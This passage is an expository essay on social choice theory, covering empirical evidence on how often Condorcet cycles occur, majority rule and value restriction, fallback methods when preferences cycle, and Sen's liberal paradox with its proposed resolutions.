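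Regenwetter, Grofman, Marley and Tsetlin examined both questions in *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006). Part of their evidence came from the American National Election Studies, large surveys in which respondents rate presidential candidates from 0 to 100. These ratings give each respondent's ordering of the three main candidates in 1968, 1980, 1992 and 1996. With so many respondents, every possible ordering occurred, so value restriction failed, but there was almost no sign of cycles. Either opposite orderings largely cancelled, as in net value restriction, or one ordering was common enough to decide the result.

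Turning ratings into orderings requires deciding which ratings count as ties. Somebody who gives two candidates 62 and 60 may have no real preference between them. But if differences of less than 10 points count as ties, some respondents' indifference will not be transitive, like that of Mr Jones in Fishburn's example. Regenwetter observes that social choice theory since Arrow has largely ignored preferences that allow intransitive indifference. The choice of threshold can change the estimated majority ranking, so a finding of no cycles is more convincing when it holds for many thresholds.

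Ballots avoid some of this difficulty because voters rank the candidates themselves. In *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, Regenwetter, Kim and colleagues (2007) analysed four presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with five candidates. Pairwise majorities, a points count and first-place votes gave largely the same results, although in theory they can conflict badly.

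*On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014), the broadest count of cycles, combines 37 studies covering 265 elections and finds 25 cycles, or 9.4%. This is close to the 8.8% limit for random voters, but the match is probably a coincidence. The elections had different numbers of options and voters, and researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without, which would raise the figure.

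Larger and more uniform collections give much lower figures. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, Tideman and Plassmann (2012) extracted 883 three-candidate contests, each with at least 350 voters, from 84 elections with ranked ballots. Cycles occurred in 0.7% of these contests and in 0.4% of similar contests constructed from the American National Election Studies for 1970 to 2004.

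Smaller groups are less likely to have a Condorcet winner. Andrew Myers (2024), in *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections*, analysed 10,354 polls from an online voting service. About 17% of the polls with at least 10 voters had no Condorcet winner, compared with 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Ties are more common in small polls and may explain part of the difference. Still, the trend is the opposite of the random model's, where cycles become slightly more frequent as the electorate grows. The trend in the polls fits an electorate with a common tendency, since chance matters less as the number of voters rises.

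Cycles do occur in public elections. In the 2021 election for Minneapolis city council's second ward, the ranked ballots showed a cycle among the three leading candidates, with narrow margins.

### Whether deliberation helps

Discussion might prevent cycles even if people still disagree. People who disagree about how much to spend may come to see the options as lying on the same line, from less spending to more, and rank them on that basis.

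List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this idea with deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. For each set of rankings, they found the ordering of the options along a line that made the largest share of participants single-peaked, then compared that share before and after deliberation.

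The share generally rose, with larger increases on issues that had received little public attention, where people had presumably thought less about the options beforehand, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase, so growing consensus does not explain the result. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of discussion from that of reading the briefing material.

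A simple calculation shows why a partial change can be useful. Suppose that a share s of a large electorate is single-peaked on a line with y in the middle, spread evenly over the four possible orderings. The rest are spread evenly over the two orderings that put y last. Three-quarters of the single-peaked voters prefer y to x, and three-quarters prefer y to z. So y beats both other options if 3s/4 is more than one half, or s is more than two-thirds. Two-thirds is exactly the share in a random electorate, so any clear rise above it is enough. If voters are spread unevenly, such a rise may not be enough. In the earlier example, 100 of the 101 voters were single-peaked and there was still a cycle.

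### Riker, Mackie and Sen

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that cycles and manipulation make it impossible to treat the result of a vote as the will of the people. Different voting methods can turn the same preferences into different results, and observers usually cannot tell whether a result was manipulated. Losing politicians also have a reason to introduce new issues, which break up a stable majority by adding dimensions. On this view, elections are valuable mainly because they let voters remove officials.

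One of Riker's cases, like Arrow's, concerned federal money for schools. In 1956, the House of Representatives adopted an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell that denied funds to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete a cycle. But the House never voted directly on that choice, so Riker had to infer this part of the cycle.

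Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) by re-examining Riker's cases and the other published examples of political cycles. Mackie concluded that almost all of them were mistaken and that none gave good reason to doubt democracy. The later counts support Mackie on how often cycles occur. They also partly answer the worry that recorded votes hide cycles, because ranked ballots reveal every pairwise majority. They are less relevant to Riker's other concern, because ballots cover only the options already put forward.

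Sen is more cautious than Mackie. In his Nobel lecture, he described the exact conditions for consistent majority decisions as much less restrictive than earlier ones but "still quite demanding", and said that many actual situations would easily violate them. The prospects for consistent majority decisions depend on how far the preferences in a society cohere or conflict. Voters may be quite united in their outrage at a government that has failed to prevent a famine. Parties can also reduce inconsistency when they negotiate over broad programmes and share some commitment to values such as fairness.

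Sen thought majority voting was especially prone to inconsistency in welfare economics, because competition over shares is central to the field. He also doubted that any voting rule was the right way to judge a society's welfare. Votes show how each person ranks the options, but not who is worse off.

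## Choosing a voting rule once the result is known

### If the preferences pass the test

A group whose preferences are value-restricted should normally choose its Condorcet winner. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) gives the strongest argument for this, comparing majority rule with all other voting rules on five requirements. Three are familiar from May's and Arrow's theorems: anonymity, which requires equal treatment of voters; neutrality, which requires equal treatment of options; and Pareto, which here means that an option cannot win if everyone prefers another available one. The other two are independence, which means that a winning option still wins if some losing options withdraw, and decisiveness, which means that there is exactly one winner, except in rare ties.

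This version of independence comes from the mathematician John Nash. It is about which option wins when the list of options gets shorter, whereas Arrow's is about how society ranks two options.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five requirements on every profile. Choosing the Condorcet winner meets them on a domain of strict orderings exactly when that domain is value-restricted. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that on any domain where another rule meets all five, choosing the Condorcet winner does too. If the other rule ever picks a different winner on a value-restricted domain, ties aside, there is some domain where choosing the Condorcet winner meets all five requirements and the other rule does not.

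To prove the first part, suppose a rule meets all five requirements on a domain that contains Condorcet's pattern. Divide the voters into n equal groups, choosing n so that no ties arise. Suppose an option loses to another when only one group prefers it. Let group 1 rank the options x, y, z, group 2 rank them y, z, x, and the other groups rank them z, x, y.

Only group 1 prefers x to z, so x would lose to z in a two-way vote. By independence, x cannot win among the three. Only group 2 prefers y to x, so y cannot win either. So z wins, and must still win if x withdraws. But groups 1 and 2 both prefer y to z, so an option also loses when two groups prefer it. Switching one more group to the ranking y, z, x each time shows that an option loses with the support of three groups, then four, and eventually n − 1. A single group can therefore defeat all the others, which contradicts the starting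 assumption. Assuming instead that a single group wins leads to a similar contradiction.

For the second part, suppose that a rule picks y over x although 60% of voters prefer x. Add a third option, z, and consider this profile:

| Share of voters | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 40% | z, y, x |
| 20% | z, x, y |
| 40% | x, z, y |

Option y cannot win, because everyone prefers z to it. Option x cannot win either, because it would have to beat y if z withdrew, and the rule picks y over x when 60% prefer x. So z wins, and it still wins against x alone, with 60% support. The rule violates neutrality, because a 60% majority decides the vote between z and x but not the one between x and y. Yet the profile is value-restricted, since z is never worst, so choosing the Condorcet winner works.

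Dasgupta and Maskin avoid ties by assuming an electorate so large that the chance of an exact split is negligible. They prefer this to assuming an odd number of voters, which is presumably true only half the time. The large-electorate assumption suits a national election, but a committee of four still needs a way to handle ties.

The theorem also depends on wanting all five requirements. Without independence, for example, the Borda count and plurality voting would meet the rest on every domain. A group that wants to protect the status quo may prefer to give up neutrality. An earlier version of the work, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998), shows that a different rule then works on the most domains. The group lists the options in order of precedence and replaces an earlier option with a later one only if everyone agrees. If the order is x,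 y, z, the result is transitive unless the domain contains both the rankings y, z, x and z, x, y. The drawback is that any single voter can block a change.

### How a third option changes a Borda result

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Suppose three voters rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. These preferences are single-peaked on a line in the order x, y, z.

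| Option | Points with z included | Points without z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 |
| y | 7 | 2 |
| z | 2 | – |

With all three options, y wins. Without z, x wins by 3 to 2, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. Every voter ranks z below y, yet anyone who wants y to win has a reason to nominate z. Choosing the Condorcet winner gives x in both cases.

Dasgupta and Maskin work out exactly when other rules satisfy independence:

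| Rule | What must be true of every triple | Strict orderings allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | It is value-restricted | Up to 4 |
| Plurality voting | Some option is never best | Up to 4 |
| Borda count | All voters agree on which option is best, which is middle or which is worst | Up to 2 |

Supporters of the Borda count can reply that its sensitivity to z is useful, because the two voters who put z between y and x may care more about the choice between x and y than the three who rank x just above y. Maskin has since become more sympathetic to this view, and in a 2024 talk, *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, called Arrow's independence condition unjustifiably strong. Maskin's weaker condition lets the social ranking of x and y depend on how many options each voter places between them, and the Borda count satisfies it. But the number of options in between is a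 poor measure of how much a voter cares if candidates or their supporters can choose who else stands.

Plurality voting can fail even when a popular compromise is available. Maskin and Sen (2016), in *How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump*, proposed replacing it in American primaries with ranked ballots that elect the Condorcet winner. A voter could still name just one candidate, which would count as ranking the others equal second. They illustrated the proposal with a hypothetical primary:

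| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Cruz |
| 35% | Cruz, Kasich, Trump |
| 25% | Kasich, Cruz, Trump |

Plurality voting elects Trump, although 60% of voters prefer either rival to him. Kasich has the fewest first choices but beats Trump by 60 to 40 and Cruz by 65 to 35, so he is the Condorcet winner. A runoff between the top two would also fail to elect him, because Cruz would win it. The preferences pass Sen's test because nobody ranks Kasich last. The numbers are invented, but Trump did fall short of a majority in each of his first 17 primary victories. In *The Rules of the Game*, Maskin (2017) considered this change to state primaries easier to achieve than replacing the Electoral College.

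### Whether voters have a reason to misreport

Choosing the Condorcet winner also gives voters little reason to lie when preferences are value-restricted. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and some voters who prefer y submit false rankings to help it. They already rank y above x, so lying cannot gain y any votes against x. Option x still beats y, so y cannot become the Condorcet winner, no matter how many of these voters lie together.

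Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, prove that no other rule combines this protection with the five requirements on any domain. As before, they set ties aside.

A more serious limit is that the false rankings must also belong to the value-restricted domain. Sometimes the ballot ensures this. If residents share the cost of a public service equally and each names a preferred level of spending, the group can adopt the median. Residents can't submit preferences that aren't single-peaked, because they submit only a number. With ranked ballots, however, voters can submit any ranking, including one that creates a cycle.

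Suppose that 100 voters have these true preferences:

| Voters | True ordering |
|---|---|
| 40 | x, y, z |
| 35 | y, x, z |
| 25 | z, x, y |

Nobody ranks x last, and x beats y by 65 to 35 and z by 75 to 25. But if the 35 supporters of y falsely report the ranking y, z, x, z beats x by 60 to 40. Since x still beats y and y beats z, there is no longer a Condorcet winner.

The outcome then depends on how the rule handles cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest drawing a winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it. Here, that set contains all three options. They prove that with this lottery, any coalition that creates a cycle risks an outcome that at least one of its members considers worse than the result of honest voting.

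This deters only cautious voters. By lying, the 35 supporters of y replace a certain win for x with equal chances of x, y and z. Somebody who strongly prefers y and sees little difference between x and z would accept that gamble. Such a plan also requires good information about other voters and many people willing to take part, so it is a bigger danger in a small committee than in a large electorate.

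### If the preferences fail but the group needs only one winner

A group that only has to pick a winner does not need a transitive ranking. Sen wrote about Condorcet winners again in 2020, and other economists have looked for conditions that guarantee one even when value restriction fails.

The economist Gabrielle Demange found such a condition in *Single-Peaked Orders on a Tree* (1982). A tree is a network with exactly one path between any two points, so Black's line is a tree without branches. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if each voter has a favourite point and, along any path away from it, likes farther points less. Residents choosing a library site in a town whose roads form no loops might have such preferences if each wants the shortest journey.

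An odd number of voters with these preferences always has a Condorcet winner. Cutting any link in the tree splits it into two parts, one of which contains more than half of the voters' favourites. If we draw an arrow along each link towards that part, following the arrows from any point leads to the winner, an option m that no arrow leaves.

For any other option y, the first link on the path from m to y has an arrow pointing back to m, so more than half of the voters have their favourites on m's side of that link. Their paths to y all pass through m, so they prefer m to y. Option m therefore beats every other option.

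In Miller's example from the first section, v lies at the centre of a star and x, y and z at the ends of its three arms:

| Voter | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, v, y, z |
| 2 | y, v, z, x |
| 3 | z, v, x, y |

Each voter likes one end best, then the centre, then the other two ends. These preferences fit the tree, so v is the Condorcet winner despite the cycle among x, y and z. On a star, an end wins if a majority ranks it first, and otherwise the centre wins. On any tree, once the group knows that voters' preferences fit, it can find the winner from their favourites alone.

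The guarantee is less robust than value restriction because it depends on which options are available. Removing v leaves only the cycle, whereas a value-restricted profile stays value-restricted whichever options are removed. A group that relies on a tree should therefore keep the compromises at the tree's branching points on the ballot.

A Condorcet winner may also exist because opposing voters cancel out. Bergstrom (2022), in *When are there Condorcet winners despite “extremist” preferences?*, applies the earlier idea of net preferences to voters who rank both extreme candidates above the centre. A three-candidate election still has a Condorcet winner if voters with exactly opposite rankings outnumber these extremist voters and no ranking left after cancelling puts the centre last.

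### If there is a cycle

When the pairwise votes show a cycle at the top, the group needs another way to decide. Take the ballots from the earlier example as given, whether or not they are honest:

| Voters | Reported ordering |
|---|---|
| 40 | x, y, z |
| 35 | y, z, x |
| 25 | z, x, y |

Option x beats y by 65 to 35, y beats z by 75 to 25, and z beats x by 60 to 40. The main ways to proceed are:

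| Method | Outcome | Drawback in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | y wins with 110 points, against 105 for x and 85 for z | 65 voters prefer x to the winner |
| Runoff between the two options with most pairwise support | x wins, beating y by 65 to 35 | 60 voters prefer z to the winner |
| Option with the smallest worst defeat | x wins, since its only defeat is 60 to 40 | 60 voters prefer z to the winner |
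| Equal lottery | x, y and z each have a one-third chance | z may win although 75 voters prefer y |
| Partial ranking that counts only two-thirds majorities | y is above z, and x is not ranked against either | There is no single winner |

Maskin and Sen suggest the runoff as an attractive fallback for their proposal. An option's pairwise support is the total number of votes it receives across all pairwise comparisons. For x, that is 65 + 40 = 105, which is also its Borda score. The runoff is therefore between the two options with the highest Borda scores, and its winner always beats the other finalist. This makes the runoff easier to defend here than the Borda count, which elects y against the wishes of 65 voters.

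Each method that names a winner gives up independence. If x wins and y withdraws, z beats x, and if y wins and z withdraws, x beats y. No fallback rule can avoid this as long as a majority decides between the two remaining options.

The fallback also affects whether people vote honestly. If the 35 supporters of y really rank the options y, x, z, their false ballots succeed under the Borda count, because y wins instead of x. They fail under the runoff and the smallest-defeat method, which still elect x. But those two methods can also reward false ballots. Suppose the three groups have 30, 49 and 21 members instead. Honest ballots elect x, which beats y by 51 to 49. If the 49 supporters of y falsely put x last, y wins the runoff against z by 79 to 21. It also wins under the smallest-defeat method, because its worst defeat, by two votes, is the smallest. A poor fallback can therefore give voters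 a reason to create a cycle, even if true preferences rarely form one.

A lottery avoids favouring any option in advance, but it leaves the result partly to luck. The chances need not be equal. A maximal lottery bases them on the margins of victory, and here it gives x a 50% chance, y 20% and z 30%. With these chances, no option has a positive average margin against the lottery. Option x, for instance, beats y by 30 votes and loses to z by 20, so its average margin is (30 × 20%) − (20 × 30%) = 0.

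A partial ranking is best when the group can delay its decision or wants a shortlist. Counting only majorities of more than two-thirds always prevents a cycle among three options. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three majorities add up to at most 200% of the voters, and at least one must be two-thirds or less. In this example, the group can eliminate z and continue discussing x and y.

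A group that has to decide immediately can reasonably use the runoff. It should agree on any fallback method before anyone sees the ballots, because afterwards each member will know which method favours their preferred option.

### If the question is who should get what

None of these methods is a good way to decide how to share resources. In the earlier cake example, two self-interested voters could replace the equal division, (2, 2, 2), with (0, 3, 3), even though the other person would end up with nothing.

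Sen considered voting natural for elections and committees, but he doubted that it can measure social welfare, for two reasons. People who do not vote have no direct influence on the result, even if their interests are at stake. Votes also do not show who is worse off. Arrow's conditions exclude that information and imply that a rule must largely ignore what the options are, so it cannot favour a division for being more equal.

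Allowing comparisons of well-being between people removes Arrow's impossibility without restricting anyone's preferences. For example, we can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is, which requires judging only who is better off, not by how much. If slices measure well-being, (2, 2, 2) ranks above (0, 3, 3) because its worst-off person has two slices instead of none.

This rule cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each option a single level and compares those levels. It satisfies Weak Pareto, because if everyone is better off under x than under y, the worst-off person under x is better off than the worst-off person under y. No single person dictates the result, since different people may be worst off under different options. The rule also satisfies a form of independence that allows for the extra information, because the ranking of x and y depends only on how well off people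 are under those two options.

Knowing how strongly each person feels does not help unless those strengths can be compared between people. Suppose people rate the options and the group adds up the ratings. If nobody can say how one person's points compare with another's, multiplying one person's ratings by ten only changes the scale, but it can change the winner. Sen points out that Arrow's theorem still holds without such comparisons.

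If people's gains and losses are comparable, the group can choose the option with the largest total well-being, as utilitarians recommend. Rough comparisons are enough to settle some questions, though not all. Sen's example is that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. But the total does not depend on how well-being is distributed, so a group that cares about equality needs a different rule, such as one that gives priority to the worst off.

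The traditional objection, which the economist Lionel Robbins made in the 1930s, is that nobody can observe and compare other people's feelings. Sen replies that people make rough comparisons all the time and that well-being need not mean feelings. He warns against relying on feelings alone, because people in lasting poverty may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things. A group could instead compare incomes, access to basic resources or, as Sen prefers, people's real opportunities to live well. This answers Robbins only in part, since members may disagree about which to measure.

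People asked to report their own needs also have a reason to exaggerate them. Dasgupta and Maskin's 2020 paper proves that, ties aside, a rule that always picks a winner and gives voters no reason to lie can use only their rankings. Under a rule that uses ratings, someone who would honestly rate two options 8 and 7 out of 10 can do better by reporting 10 and 1. A group that wants to take need into account should therefore look for evidence harder to exaggerate, such as income records or medical assessments.

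## Why value restriction does not protect individual rights

Majority voting also gives everyone an equal say in decisions that concern only one person. Suppose Ann and two neighbours vote on whether her living room should be painted pink or white. Ann prefers pink and the other two prefer white, so white wins by 2 to 1. With only two options, no cycle can form and there are no triples to check for value restriction, yet Ann has no protected say over her own walls. Sen (1970) began *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with the common complaint that majority decision is illiberal, and used the colour of a person's walls to illustrate it.

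Letting Ann decide would violate anonymity, one of the conditions in May's theorem, because the result would depend on who cast which vote. Value restriction can't protect her either, because a right belongs to a particular person and value restriction limits only which orderings occur in a group, not who holds them.

### Sen's 1970 theorem

The 1970 theorem covers far more than majority voting. A person is decisive over a pair of options when society must rank the pair as that person does, whichever option they prefer. Minimal liberalism requires at least two people to be decisive over at least one pair each. The options in a pair are meant to differ only in something private, such as the colour of Ann's walls, but the proof doesn't depend on this. Requiring only one decisive person would be too weak, since a dictatorship would meet that requirement.

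A social decision function is a rule that always leaves at least one best option. Sen proved that no such rule can satisfy minimal liberalism together with two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and Weak Pareto (also called the Pareto principle).

Arrow's theorem also requires a transitive social ranking and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Sen's requires neither, so giving them up does not help.

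Sen's example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. In option a Prude reads it, in b Lewd reads it, and in c nobody does. From best to worst, Prude ranks the options c, a, b. He prefers that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd ranks them a, b, c, because he would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

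Whether Prude reads a book is Prude's business, so he is decisive over a and c. Lewd is decisive over b and c for the same reason. The social ranking must then satisfy three requirements:

- c is above a, because Prude prefers it.
- b is above c, because Lewd prefers it.
- a is above b, because both prefer it.

This is a cycle, so whichever option society picks, another ranks above it.

The same conflict arises with any two people and any two pairs. Suppose Ann is decisive over x and y, and Ben over y and z. Suppose also that Ann ranks z over x over y, Ben ranks y over z over x, and everyone else prefers z to x. Then x is above y by Ann's right, y is above z by Ben's, and z is above x by unanimity.

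If the pairs have no option in common, let Ben be decisive over z and w instead. Ann ranks the options w, x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, w, x, and everyone else prefers w to x and y to z. Then Ann's right puts x above y, unanimity puts y above z, Ben's right puts z above w, and unanimity puts w above x. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

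*Theory Sen* contains a version of the proof that a computer can check with the proof assistant Isabelle. The philosopher Hun Chung later extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, Chung proved that the conflict can still occur, despite some earlier hope that this diversity of perspectives would soften it.

### The book example passes the 1966 test

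Prude and Lewd hold the same two orderings as the pair of voters in the earlier example of tied votes, so they are value-restricted in three ways: a is never worst, b never best and c never in the middle. A third voter makes the number odd, so if that voter agrees with either Prude or Lewd, the 1966 theorem guarantees a transitive majority ranking:

| | Third voter agrees with Prude (c, a, b) | Third voter agrees with Lewd (a, b, c) |
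|---|---|---|
| a against b | a wins 3 to 0 | a wins 3 to 0 |
| b against c | c wins 2 to 1 | b wins 2 to 1 |
| a against c | c wins 2 to 1 | a wins 2 to 1 |
| Majority ranking | c, a, b | a, b, c |
| Right that the majority overrides | Lewd's, over b and c | Prude's, over a and c |

Adding more voters would not change this. If an odd number of people hold only these two orderings, the more common one becomes the majority ranking, and both orderings violate somebody's right.

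If rights instead settle the protected pairs and a majority vote settles the remaining one, then c ranks above a, b ranks above c, and a beats b by 3 to 0. The cycle returns even though the voters' orderings are value-restricted.

The proof of the 1966 theorem for strict orderings requires any two winning groups to have a member in common. With individual rights, this condition fails, because Prude alone is a winning group for one pair of alternatives and Lewd alone is a winning group for another.

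The ranking b, c, a is transitive and respects both rights, since Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't have to. But it puts b above a, even though everyone prefers a to b. Value restriction therefore ensures that majority voting gives a transitive ranking, but not that this ranking respects individual rights. Nor does it ensure that any transitive ranking can respect both those rights and unanimous preferences.

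Extremal restriction, the condition that works for any number of voters, would exclude the book example. If Lewd ranks the options a, b, c, anyone who prefers c to a must rank them c, b, a, and Prude does not. But the condition does not protect anyone from being outvoted. If Prude did rank them c, b, a and two others ranked them a, b, c, the majority would still put a (Prude reads the book) above c (nobody reads it).

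### Blau's condition on meddlesome preferences

The restrictions that do help protect individual rights concern how people regard each other's private affairs. Julian Blau proposed the best known of them in 1975. As Gigliotti (1986) explains in *Comment on Craven*, Blau called people meddlesome if they care more about someone else's choice than about their own. Orderings don't record strength of preference, so Blau judged it by how far apart the options are in a person's ordering.

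By this measure, both Prude and Lewd are meddlesome:

| | Own pair | The other person's pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prude (c, a, b) | c and a, one place apart | c and b, two places apart |
| Lewd (a, b, c) | b and c, one place apart | a and c, two places apart |

If Prude cared more about his own reading than about Lewd's, he might rank the options c, b, a. He and Lewd would then disagree about a and b, so the Pareto principle would not apply, and their rights would give the ranking b, c, a without conflict.

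When only two people have rights, over one pair each, both have to be meddlesome for the conflict to arise. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle by themselves, because each person's ordering is transitive. Adding a single right can't create one either, because its holder would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the next. So the cycle has to use both rights, as in the proof above. Each person's ordering then places their own pair within the span of the other's, which makes both people meddlesome. Ann's ordering w, x, y, z, for example, has her own pair in the middle and Ben's at the two ends.

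With three rights-holders, excluding meddlesome preferences is no longer enough. Suppose six options, a to f, and these orderings:

| Person | Decisive over | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | f, a, d, e, b, c |
| 2 | c and d | b, c, f, a, d, e |
| 3 | e and f | d, e, b, c, f, a |

In each person's ranking, the two options in every protected pair are exactly three places apart, so nobody cares more about another's pair than about their own. Yet individual rights place a above b, c above d and e above f, while everyone prefers b to c, d to e and f to a. Together these rankings form a cycle of all six options. The profile is not value-restricted, because the three people rank b, d and f in Condorcet's pattern.

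### Tolerance and empathy

Gigliotti describes several other restrictions. Some of them assume separable preferences, meaning that a person's view on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. The table shows what each would do to Prude's ordering in the book example:

| Restriction | What it requires | Who has to meet it | Prude's ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal tolerance (Christian Seidl, 1975) | Indifference between options that differ only in matters that others control | Everyone | b and c tied, then a |
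| Extremely liberal preferences (Friedrich Breyer, 1977) | When two options differ in the matter a person controls, that matter alone decides the person's preference | All but one person, if preferences are separable | b and c in either order, then a |
| Empathetic preferences (Breyer and Gigliotti, 1980) | Agreement with whoever is decisive over a pair | One person, if everyone's preferences are separable | b, c, a |

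Each restriction works by removing Prude's preference for a over b, and with it the unanimity that completes the cycle.

The conflict can be avoided in similar ways when a group has to agree on what is true rather than on what to choose. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, considered groups that let some members settle certain questions because they are experts on them or are especially affected. Suppose one expert decides whether a chemical is in the water and another decides whether residents are at risk. The first believes that the chemical is present and residents are at risk, and the second denies both, but they agree that if the chemical is present, residents are at risk. If the group accepts each expert's answer to their assigned question, it concludes that the chemical is present and nobody is at risk, so it has to reject the if-then statement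 that both experts accept. Dietrich and List found that the problem disappears if the questions assigned to different people are suitably unconnected, or if people have no opinion on each other's questions or defer to each other on them.

### Tolerance under majority voting

These restrictions reconcile rights with unanimity, but they don't stop a majority from overriding a right. If Prude and a third voter both rank the options c, b, a, neither is meddlesome, yet together they outvote Lewd on whether he may read the book.

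Under majority voting, a person's choice is safe only if enough others support it. In *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* (1982), Craven therefore proposed treating liberalism as an attitude that voters hold, not as a feature of the voting rule. A voter is liberal towards someone over a pair of options if the voter adopts that person's strict preference between them. If enough voters do this to form a majority, the person's preferred option wins.

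Such deference can also make cycles less likely. Craven calculated that with three random voters and three options, a, b and c, the probability of a cycle falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 27 if voter 2 always agrees with voter 1 about b and c, and voter 3 always agrees with voter 2 about a and b.

In the book example, however, a third voter who defers to the other two creates a majority cycle. Deferring to Prude about a and c and to Lewd about b and c means ranking the options b, c, a. Prude ranks them c, a, b and Lewd ranks them a, b, c, so the three orderings form Condorcet's pattern. Both rights have majority support, but a still beats b by 2 to 1. The original profile was value-restricted, and it became cyclic because the third voter respected both rights. If Prude also deferred to Lewd about b and c, he too would rank the options b, c, a, and majority voting would give a transitive ranking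 that respects both rights.

Deference can also fail when a voter defers to three different people over three pairs, because the resulting preferences may form a cycle that no ordering can match. If one person always wants to agree with another who always wants to disagree, there may be no stable set of preferences. Craven proved that everyone's preferences can be made consistent if the only links between them are commitments to agree and no voter's commitments contradict each other.

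The main objection to relying on tolerant preferences is that rights matter most when others are intolerant. Gigliotti notes that freedom of speech needs protection because some people will say things that others don't want to hear. People may also support a constitutional right while disliking how others use it. Craven accepts that a group's rights will disappear if its opponents have enough power, and regards this as a realistic feature of the approach.

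In 1983 Sen also asked what a society should do when people's preferences do not fit the restriction, and whether it should try to change them. Gigliotti repeats both questions. Teaching people to be tolerant may itself involve coercion. The problem is particularly serious for the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and faces a version of the same paradox, but that restricting the domain does not easily resolve it.

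### Preferences that people choose not to press

Sen's own 1976 response leaves people's preferences unchanged but lets them decide which of those preferences should count. Craven describes the economist Kotaro Suzumura's version, in which a liberal individual asks for a preference to count only if it is compatible with other people's preferences over their own protected pairs.

Suppose Lewd is liberal in this sense. He would still like Prude to read the book, but he accepts that Prude's preference should settle the ranking of c and a. He also wants his own preference for b over c to count. Together these two preferences put b above a, so he can't consistently ask for his preference for a over b to count too. The Pareto principle then doesn't apply to a and b, and the social ranking is b, c, a.

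One such person is enough, even a third party with no stake in either right. The 1970 paper had already suggested that liberty may ultimately depend more on people developing values that respect each other's choices than on the rules for social choice.

This solution gives up the usual Pareto principle, since everybody still prefers a to b. The defence is that a shared preference should count for less if it partly reflects a wish to control what someone else reads. Critics can reply that the solution also depends on somebody's goodwill. If Prude and Lewd both insist that all their preferences count, and there is no tolerant third party, the original conflict remains.

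### Rights as limits on what is put to a vote

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should not enter the social ranking. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. If Prude decides not to read the book, option a is ruled out. If Lewd decides to read it, c is ruled out too, and society has no vote to take because only one option remains.

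For a group that uses majority voting, the most practical reply is to keep private matters off the ballot and vote on the rest. This fits well with the 1966 theorem, because removing options changes neither the restrictions nor the number of concerned voters in the remaining triples.

The objection is that this gives rights priority over unanimity without reconciling the two. Prude and Lewd end up with b although both prefer a, and taking a off the ballot does not change that preference. The group also has to decide which matters are private, and people may disagree. Gigliotti's example is someone who paints a house pink, which the neighbours have to look at. The outside of a house is much harder to classify than Ann's living room.

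### Rights as control over one's own actions

Another reply is that Sen's theorem misdescribes what a right is. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, contrast two approaches. In Sen's, a right restricts which outcomes society may choose, given the person's preferences. In the other, which Wulf Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura set out in 1992, a right specifies what a person may do and what others must or must not do to them. For instance, the right to criticise the government requires the government not to punish its critics, however anyone ranks the outcomes.

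An example with clothes shows why the difference matters. Ann and Ben can each wear a white or a blue shirt. Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to look different from Ann. Suppose each is decisive over any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt:

| Ann's shirt | Ben's shirt | Who would prefer to have chosen the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | Ben |
| White | Blue | Ann |
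| Blue | Blue | Ben |
| Blue | White | Ann |

Every outcome violates somebody's right in Sen's sense, even without the Pareto principle. Gibbard discovered this kind of conflict in 1974. In ordinary life, however, Ann and Ben would each get dressed and one would be disappointed, but nobody would say that either had lost the right to choose a shirt. The example could not arise if their preferences were separable, because each would then prefer one colour whatever the other wore.

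Robert Sugden also argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) that Sen's 1970 theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty, and that Sen's 1983 defence of it fails. In his Nobel lecture, Sen partly agreed. He distinguished the process aspect of liberty (being in charge of one's own choices) from its opportunity aspect (being able to achieve what one would choose in one's private life). The theorem deals only with the opportunity aspect, and Sen agreed with Sugden and with Gaertner and colleagues that this is insufficient.

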